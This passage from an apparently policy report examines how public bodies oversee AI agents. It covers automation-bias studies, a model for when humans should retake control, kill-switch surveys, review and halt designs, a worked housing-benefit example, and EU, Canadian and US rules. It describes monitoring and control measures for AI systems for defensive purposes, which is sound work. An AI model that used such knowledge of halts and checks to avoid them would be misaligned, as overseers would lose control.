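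Dutch police officers were similarly selective in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might miss an error that fits their expectations, even if they would catch one that surprised them. Likewise, benefit officials who already suspect that claimants under-report their income are less likely to notice when an agent assumes this too often.

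People may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Military training may have made the cadets more sceptical without making them better at recognising good advice, though cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

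These results do not give a single rate at which people catch errors. The strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people must answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how officials handle wrong advice in their real work. Hotline staff there decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and since August 2016 they have also had risk scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. After the launch, the county discovered that the tool was miscalculating some inputs and therefore some scores.

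*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more out of 20, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Staff investigated 66% of all calls with this label but only 57% of those labelled by mistake, which means they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels.

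Staff also noticed scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the calls that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. The staff therefore seem to have recognised real need.

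The result is encouraging, but staff still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Many of the miscalculated scores were also close to the correct ones. A "correct" score here is only what the tool would have produced with the right inputs, so the study shows that staff can compensate for bad data but provides less evidence about whether they would notice a flaw in the model itself.

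De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the job helped. Staff knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which showed the right information even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also done the work for years without a score. An official who receives only an agent's summary of a claim has neither advantage. Having a person in the process is not enough, since Michigan's staff were involved in many of the wrong MiDAS fraud findings.

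### Loss of practice

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether staff who joined after the tool's launch would do as well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), arguing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and let people's skills decline. Green applies her argument to government. An agency adopts an algorithm because it outperforms the staff at some task, then asks the same staff to check its work, which is harder than doing the task.

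In an invented example, 50 officials decide 2,000 claims a day, or 40 each. An agent takes over and passes 2% of the claims to them, so each official now sees fewer than one a day, usually an unusual one. After two years, nobody in the office has recently decided an ordinary claim, but they would have to decide thousands of them if the agent stopped.

Offices can also lose skill when experienced people leave. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) retells the case of Indiana, which replaced career caseworkers' interviews of Medicaid and food stamp applicants with online forms and a central call centre. The new call-centre staff lacked the experience to judge complicated cases, and refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana used ordinary automation with no modern AI, but the case fits law professor Michael Karanicolas's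 warning about dismissing experienced officials.

Direct measurements of skill before and after AI are rare, and the best known comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures:

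| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes do not explain it. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients, the season or some other trend could account for part of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

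The evidence is also indirect for government offices. A doctor has to spot an adenoma as a small shape in a moving picture, while an official can reread a file, look up the rule or ask a colleague, so administrative skills should be easier to recover. But the Polish doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed out possible adenomas. An agent that settles whole cases leaves officials with far less practice, possibly for years rather than months.

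### A model of when to take back control

If people cannot watch an agent all the time, somebody has to decide when they should step in and when to hand the work back. Yan and colleagues turned this into a mathematical problem after finding that an agent's recent errors help to predict its next ones. In their model, a project runs either under human direction with AI assistance or under an AI system alone. The rate of new errors at any moment is:

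current error rate = ordinary error rate + what remains of the effect of each past error

Each error makes further errors more likely, and this effect fades with time. The controller, a computer program that decides who should be in charge, receives:

- the time and the current quality of the project
- who is in charge now
- when past errors happened and of what type
- the AI system's latest recommendation, if the AI is in charge.

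The controller then sets how urgently to change who is in charge and, during human control, what the human does and how much effort goes into checking. It tries to maximize the value of the work minus the costs of operation, checking and handovers and a penalty for instability. It doesn't use a fixed threshold, such as three errors in an hour. It learned its policy by trial and error on simulated projects. In Yan and colleagues' example, takeover became more urgent after errors, and handing back control became more urgent as time passed without errors.

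The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors trigger one another. In simulations that began under AI control, the human was in charge 46.4% of the time at the baseline strength, 0.9% at half that strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. An office that underestimated this strength could choose almost no supervision when it needed a great deal.

The fixed cost of human control mattered nearly as much. When it rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the human share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%, errors increased and the final quality of the work declined. The policy was still the best one the program could find, because the program was set up to balance quality against cost. A public body using such a model would have to decide how to weigh a wrongly stopped benefit against an hour of an official's salary.

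The learned policy scored better than permanent human control or permanent AI control, but only in a simulation where Yan and colleagues set the effect of checking themselves. They assume that checking weakens the knock-on effect of errors and that errors come to light promptly. The second assumption would not have held in Robodebt, because a controller that receives no reports of errors has no reason to take over. The model also omits loss of practice, so its human is just as capable after a long absence.

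It is not designed for emergencies either, because the controller sets the rate of switching, not the exact moment. At a constant two switches an hour, the average wait for a takeover is 30 minutes, and the chance of a takeover within 10 minutes is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

### How many US agencies can stop an agent

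Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page white paper, reports that 29% of survey respondents said their agency has a documented "kill switch" procedure, meaning written steps for shutting an AI agent down. GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports that the firm surveyed more than 200 technology executives across government in March. PYMNTS describes the result as fewer than a third of US federal agencies, but the share of agencies could differ from 29% because several respondents may work for the same one.

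Most respondents' agencies did not yet have agents in regular use. 15% said their agencies had fully or partly introduced them, and 22% were running a pilot. An agency with no agents has little reason to write instructions for stopping one, and the white paper gives no separate figure for agencies that have them.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. 84% reported documented policies for escalating problems and 79% reported structured reviews after incidents, but only 8% had a defined framework for responding to incidents. Perhaps some people counted their agency's general computing policies in one answer but not in another. ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey, sells software for managing AI agents, and the white paper recommends combining oversight on a single platform.

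Two smaller surveys also found gaps. MeriTalk reports that 94% of 100 federal IT decision-makers considered their organisations prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined human review or escalation. That is far below the 84% with escalation policies in the larger survey, which suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the question's wording. ExecutiveBiz reports that 22% of 105 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers said their organisations had not settled who is responsible when an agent causes a security incident or an operational failure. In those organisations, the third condition, authority, is probably in doubt too.

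The claim is fair if it is worded as "29% of respondents in one sponsored survey". The survey did not measure how many agencies could stop an agent today. Some staff might be able to revoke an agent's login within minutes without a written procedure, and others might have a procedure they have never tried.

### Review everything, review some cases, or set limits

To keep control of an agent, officials can review every decision, review only exceptions and samples, or rely on technical limits and appeals. Federal executives seem to favour a mixture. In a GovExec white paper, 79% said their agencies required a person to approve every action involving data on national security, critical infrastructure or emergencies. For high-risk data such as benefit claims, 78% required approval only before high-risk actions, and for lower risks more than 90% preferred periodic checks. The paper's conclusion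 describes the 79% as people who "want" human control, which is weaker than a requirement.

Reviewing every decision gives a person the chance to catch each mistake before it takes effect, but whether this reduces errors depends on how accurate the reviewers are. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers spend 10 minutes on each case. They correct half of the wrong decisions (100) but also wrongly change 1% of the right ones (98). The office could instead review only the 500 cases that software flags as unusual, which contain 120 of the 200 errors.

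| | Review all 10,000 | Review 500 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed, at 7.5 hours a day | 222 | 11 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 100 | 60 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed | 98 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions left at the end | 198 | 144 |

Full review needs twenty times as many staff and leaves more people with a wrong decision, because the new mistakes almost cancel out the corrections. If reviewers corrected 90% of the wrong decisions they saw and wrongly changed only 0.1% of the right ones, full review would leave fewer errors, about 30 compared with about 92 under flagged review. An office therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy before choosing between the two, for instance by giving them closed cases with known answers.

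When people review only flagged cases, they miss errors that look normal, which in the example means 80 wrong decisions a day. The agent that mistook a landlord's new name for a change of address might have flagged none of those cases. Reviewing a random sample guards against this. If a bad update raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, a daily sample of 100 decisions would contain about ten errors instead of two, and even reviewers who missed half of them would probably notice within a few days. A fault that affected only ten people a day would be much harder to find, since the sample would include one of them about every ten days.

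Technical limits work even if no one notices the failure as it happens. If the city had capped the agent at 50 suspensions a day, the mistake about the landlord would have affected 50 households before a person had to approve further suspensions. Yan and colleagues likewise treat restricted permissions and separation from live systems as the first line of defence, with human supervision for the remaining risks. But designers can only limit the harms they think of, and an agent can make many wrong decisions without exceeding any limit.

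Appeals can reveal those mistakes, because the tenants know they have not moved. But they leave the work of correcting mistakes to people who have already lost money. As Green notes, many lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and the harm continues while they wait. Tribunal rulings on Robodebt helped only the people who had brought the cases. Appeals would protect more people if an office grouped them by cause each week and gave someone the authority to suspend the agent when similar complaints accumulate.

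Full review makes most sense where decisions are few, serious and hard to reverse, such as taking a child from a family. For thousands of routine decisions, reviewing flagged cases and random samples, with a firm cap, is likely to achieve more with the same staff. Either way, reviewers need the original documents, as the Allegheny staff had, and enough time to read them. Green considers it promising for reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. This would also keep them in practice, but it would use up much of the time the agent saves.

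## Fallback and containment: what is proposed and what the law requires

Overriding an agent stops the harm, but the public still needs the service it was providing. Officials can prepare for this with containment, which limits the damage a system does before anyone intervenes, and fallback, which keeps the service going afterwards. Some of the designs below come from real failures, and others are only proposals.

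| Design | Failure it limits | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased introduction | Wrong decisions | Old and new systems run side by side | In use, but rarely measured |
| Limits on the number or value of actions | Wrong decisions | Genuine surges wait for a person | Proposed for agents |
| Automatic halt when errors jump | Wrong decisions | False alarms, time spent checking samples | Proposed for public decisions |
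| Separate regions or services | Both | Duplicate equipment and staff | Worked in Daejeon, failed at Microsoft |
| Reversible actions | Wrong decisions | Slower payments | Refunds worked for Robodebt's debts, not for its other harm |
| Simpler standby program | Stoppages | A second program to maintain | Proposed for agents |
| Paper and telephone | Stoppages | Slow, and staff must enter the data later | Used in several real outages |
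| Trained reserve staff | Both | Salaries and practice time | DWP moved staff in an emergency; not measured for agents |
| Drills with the AI switched off | Both | Slower service during the drill | Proposed; some organisations drill ordinary standby systems |
| Contracts that allow a change of supplier | Loss of a supplier | Repeated testing of a second model | Quick for US chatbots, slow at the Pentagon |

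### Limiting the damage

In a phased introduction, an office gives the agent one district or one kind of claim and extends its work only if it performs well. If the first phase covers 5% of claims, a fault can affect no more than 5% of them. *Governing with AI* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues) recommends starting small and measuring the effects on staff workloads and fairness as well as on service quality. It cites Denmark's phased approach but gives no results from it. A small trial can miss faults that appear only at scale, so each larger phase needs its own test. Waymo's remote team, for example, coped until hundreds of cars needed help at once.

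Ordinary software outside the agent counts the agent's actions and blocks any more once the total reaches a maximum. The office needs this limit as well as one on each action, because 10,000 wrong payments of €40 would all pass a €50 limit per payment. The software cannot distinguish a fault from a real surge in need, such as in the week after a flood, so someone who can raise the limit has to be on duty.

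An automatic halt stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. Recital 75 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, describes such mechanisms as letting a system safely interrupt its own operation. Whether a halt catches a failure depends heavily on what it measures. Robodebt was wrong from its first day, so comparing each week's errors with the previous week's would have shown nothing unusual. To detect the errors, officials would have had to compare its debts with people's payslips.

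Separation means that each region or service has its own database, logins and copy of the software. This keeps a fire or an intruder in one from affecting the others, but regions that use the same model will still make the same wrong decisions. Updating one region a week before the others reduces that risk, but it means treating residents differently for that week.

Officials can make an action reversible by delaying it. If an office holds a changed payment for two days, it can correct any mistake found in that time before the money is sent. Other actions can't be undone this way. If a tenant loses a flat because a benefit stopped, the tenant does not get it back when the office corrects the file.

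### Keeping the service going

A standby program for an AI agent could be a short list of fixed rules that keeps paying the last approved amount and renews claims where nothing has changed. It needs no language model, so it would survive a bad model update or the loss of a supplier. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can be too much for a person to follow, so a standby program with enough rules to cover every case would be hard to check in a hurry. To survive a fire, the program would also have to run at a different site from the agent, as the standby systems in South Korea's reforms are meant to.

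Simple substitutes such as paper and telephone work best where staff need little information from the failed system. South Korean health centres, for example, reported infections on a short online form. A benefits office has to keep some of that information elsewhere, at least a recent list of who receives how much. Offices should also keep copies of blank forms and staff telephone numbers outside the system.

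Reserve staff normally do other work but know how to decide a claim. Régis and colleagues want public servants to learn to recognise when a system is likely to fail and how to carry out the fallback. A drill with the agent switched off for a day would test both and show how many cases people handle in that time. An office needs that number to estimate how fast its backlog would grow.

A contract can make it easier to change suppliers if it gives the office its logs, instructions and test cases in a form another company can use, and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model. Small governments may be unable to get such terms alone. Régis and colleagues propose that several governments negotiate together, as some did for vaccines, to obtain audit rights and portable data. They also warn against building everything in-house, which would create new single points of failure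 inside government. Even good contract terms offer little protection against a government ban or a safety suspension.

### A housing-benefit office, worked through

Suppose a housing-benefit office in an EU city receives 1,000 cases a day. All the figures in this example are invented. The office gives its AI agent different powers over three groups of cases:

| Cases | Number a day | What the agent does | What officials do |
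|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals, and increases of up to €50 a week | 600 | Decides alone | Check a random 50, at 10 minutes each |
| New claims and reductions | 300 | Drafts the decision | Read the documents and sign, 10 minutes each |
| Suspensions and demands for repayment | 100 | Gathers the documents | Decide, 30 minutes each |

This takes officials about 108 hours a day, or 15 people working 7.5 hours each. The agent may settle at most 800 cases a day on its own, which leaves some room for busy days, and every changed amount is held for two working days before payment. If a fault added €50 a week to all 800 cases, one day's decisions would cost €40,000 a week, but officials would have those two days to cancel them.

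**What triggers a halt.** Ordinary software withdraws the agent's access to live cases if any of these things happens:

- Officials find three or more wrong decisions in the daily sample of 50.
- The agent proposes more than twice the usual number of suspensions, as it might if it mistook a landlord's new name for a change of address.
- The population register or the identity check stops responding.
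- The supplier changes the model before the office has tested the new version.

The threshold of three is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the agent normally gets 1% of these decisions wrong, the sample will contain three or more errors by chance on about 1.4% of days, causing three or four false alarms a year. A threshold of two would cause about 22. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a threshold of three has an 89% chance of stopping the agent on the first day, assuming officials recognise every error they see. If they miss half, as some human reviewers might, the chance is 46% on the first day and 71% by the end of the second.

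A named duty manager, or her deputy, runs the service during a halt. She calls in 12 reserve caseworkers from other departments, who each spend one day a month deciding real claims by hand. She can also order a halt herself by phoning the city's network team, who can block the agent's login.

Without the agent's drafts, a new claim or a reduction takes 30 minutes, the same as a suspension, so the 27 people can only just manage those 400 cases a day. A standby program renews the 400 simplest claims each day. The other 200 routine cases wait, and those households keep receiving their last approved amount. After a halt of five working days, 1,000 cases are waiting.

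**When the agent gets its authority back.** The manager restores its powers in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, during the halt | Decide 500 closed cases, with no access to live ones | Staff have found the cause, at least 495 answers are right, and the original error does not recur |
| Sign-off, two days | Draft 200 routine cases and 300 new claims and reductions a day | Officials check every draft, and at most 8 of the 400 routine ones are wrong |
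| Normal powers | Work within the original limits | The duty manager signs the handover |

Before the second stage, staff also compare the agent's unfinished actions with the payment records so that the restart does not repeat a payment. The two sign-off days need only 18 of the 27 people, so the other nine can review decisions the agent made before the halt. The backlog stays at 1,000 cases on those days. Afterwards the agent can handle 200 more cases a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another five days. The whole interruption lasts 12 working days. The daily limit that contains a fault also slows the recovery, but keeping the reserve staff on for routine cases would cut the last five days to about two.

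The design resembles the "bounded autonomy" that Sharma and Pursiainen propose for infrastructure. They distinguish four arrangements: the AI acts alone within safety limits, a person supervises and can interrupt it, a person must approve each important action, or people set strategic goals and limits. A system may need to switch between these as conditions change. They put restoring a service under the third arrangement, which resembles the sign-off stage here. Their proposal rests on reasoning and existing standards rather than tests, and nobody has tested the housing example either.

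The numbers are for a failure of the agent alone. If a fire also destroyed the register and the case files, officials could not decide 400 cases a day, however many of them there were. The office would use a copy stored elsewhere to pay everyone the last approved amount, and would take urgent new claims on paper.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, which include the housing office's agent. The relevant entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems used "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities" to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An office therefore cannot avoid the rules by hiring a contractor. The European Commission's *Essential Services* confirms that the high-risk class includes automated decisions on eligibility. The class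 excludes tools that only suggest which official should assess a claim, and tools that use anonymised data to suggest services and fill in the forms.

It is less clear which transport systems the class covers. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it includes safety components in the management of road traffic, so an AI controller for traffic signals could come under it. A program that plans school buses, like the one in Louisville, is harder to classify.

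Three articles deal most directly with containment and fallback. The first two cover how the supplier designs the system, and the third covers the public body that uses it.

| Article | Duty | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop the system so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state" | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
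| 15, robustness | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans" |
| 26, duties of users | Overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority"; the body must monitor the system and suspend it if it may present a risk | Logs kept for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the supplier to help overseers understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. It does not define a safe state, and halting a benefits agent would hardly be safe for the tenants if it also stopped regular payments.

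The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience but leaves backup plans optional. A supplier could comply without one, for example by making the software better at handling incomplete files, but that would not help an office whose data centre has burned down.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a public body to inform the supplier and the regulator "without undue delay", and to suspend the system, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A similar duty in Australia would have given officials a clear legal reason to suspend Robodebt in early 2017, although ministers who denied the problem might also have denied that the duty applied. The article also requires logs to be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with Robodebt's detection time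 of about 18 months, and logs for benefits systems should be kept for years.

None of the three articles requires a public body to keep reserve staff, paper forms or a second program. A public body could follow them exactly, stop the system in time and then have no way to process claims. Other laws on public services may require a fallback, but the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly protect people from harm caused by the system and do little to keep the service running when the system is unavailable.

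### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were behind schedule. The amendments that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that date.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for listed uses, including public benefits |
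| 2 August 2028 | New systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use |

A city that introduces its benefits agent in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exception gives the city a reason to keep an old design, even where a better way to halt the agent or a new model would make it safer. Whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change is debatable.

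Outside testing will also be limited. Among the listed uses, independent assessors cover only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, so the supplier of a benefits agent will normally check its own compliance.

The law already requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. An office could meet this duty with a course on the agent and still have staff who are out of practice at deciding claims without it.

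### Canada, the United States and official advice

Canada addresses continuity more directly. As it stood in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required "strategies, plans and/or measures to support IT and business continuity management". The directive binds federal departments, but it is an internal government rule rather than a law passed by parliament. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, so it includes tools that only advise an official.

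How much a department must do depends on the system's impact level, from one to four. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the level using a score that takes into account how long a decision's effects last and whether it can be reversed. This is a sensible basis for choosing a fallback, since a suspended rent payment needs a faster one than a delayed library card. However, the words "and/or" mean that a department could comply with a written plan and no one trained to carry it out. The directive does require staff training, but in how to review, explain and oversee the system.

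In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe where practicable, and offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply and had to stop using systems that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the states, so it does not cover Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals.

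In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of five countries issued guidance on agentic AI. Like much of what governments publish on contingency planning, it is advice, and public bodies may depart from it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says a plan should cover actions such as orderly degradation, shutdown and "fallback to a manual mode", and notes that an organisation can keep working at the level it needs without every system recovering fully. This non-binding advice gives the housing office more practical help than anything in Articles 14 and 15.

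Schleswig-Holstein, a German state, has gone further on individual decisions. Régis and colleagues describe its "AI objection", which lets a person have an automated decision set aside and reconsidered by an official, without being worse off for asking. If a fault affected thousands of people, officials would have to reconsider all their cases in the same few weeks, so this right also depends on staff who can still decide a case.

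### Whether fallback staff cancel the savings

An office saves nothing by using the agent if it keeps enough staff to work without it. In the housing example, deciding all 1,000 cases by hand takes 350 hours a day, or 47 people. With the agent, the office needs only 15. At €50,000 a post, cutting the other 32 posts would save €1.6 million a year, before the cost of the agent.

| Fallback | Cost a year | Saving left |
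|---|---|---|
| 32 full-time reserve staff | €1.6 million | None |
| 12 full-time reserve staff and a standby program | €600,000 plus the program | €1 million, less the program |
| 12 people borrowed from other departments, practising one day a month, and a standby program | About €33,000 plus the program | About €1.57 million, less the program |

The objection holds for full cover but is much weaker against partial cover, which works here because the office has decided in advance which cases can wait. Borrowing staff, the cheapest option, takes 60 working days from other departments during a five-day halt. When DWP moved staff to the telephones in 2026, their usual work likewise went undone. Borrowing also fails if a shared platform stops every department at once, so a government that uses one needs some reserve that belongs to no single office.

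### Whether plans work under stress

*Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) argues that a system can be an "institutional mirage", which looks well governed on paper but has safeguards that depend on electricity, networks and staff that disappear in a crisis. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck facilities in Bahrain and the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, which later became one of FedAI's partners. Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the region. The UAE wants to keep AI inside the country for legal control, but doing so would not have protected against the drones.

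Her other example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, where a digital payroll program serves more than 800,000 people. The region had 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. She asks whether, if the government added AI to the payroll, anyone could still pause or overrule it when the network was down and the records were incomplete.

She recommends settling this before a government signs the contract, while it still has bargaining power. She says the contract should require a description of the data and its known limits, a log of decisions, a procedure that names who can pause or reverse them, and a reduced mode of operation for when data, connections or staff fall below a set level. She wants the list kept short, because heavy rules would shut out local firms and encourage suppliers to comply in their paperwork but not in practice.

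These terms are good, but they are only a proposal, and writing them into a contract would not guarantee that they work in an emergency. South Korea's data centre had written instructions for a battery fire, but they were on one official's computer. Régis and colleagues think short political cycles favour visible modernisation and leave recovery plans incomplete or untested, and they recommend stress tests. Drills are the best available way to address this problem because they show whether the named person answers the telephone and whether the reduced mode works, although a drill under normal conditions is easier than a real emergency such as a night of drone attacks.

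### Whether redundancy makes systems more fragile

Every standby system has its own faults, needs its own updates and gives attackers another way in. The switch to it can also fail. In the earlier example of two independent systems, each down 1% of the time, the office lost about 53 minutes a year. If the switch fails one time in ten, downtime rises to 1% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.109% of the year, or about 9.5 hours.

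The strongest evidence for this objection is that Microsoft's automatic protections spread the overload in November. A related problem occurred in 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and emergency services, according to Régis and colleagues. A second server running the same software would have crashed as well.

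The objection is strongest against a standby that copies the main system's complexity. A stored list of last month's payments has little that can break and doesn't need the language model or the agent's tools. But paying from the list is less fair to people whose circumstances have changed, and officials have to correct the amounts later. For a few days, this is usually better than paying nobody, but in an outage that lasts months, as Hackney's did, the list would become wrong for many households.
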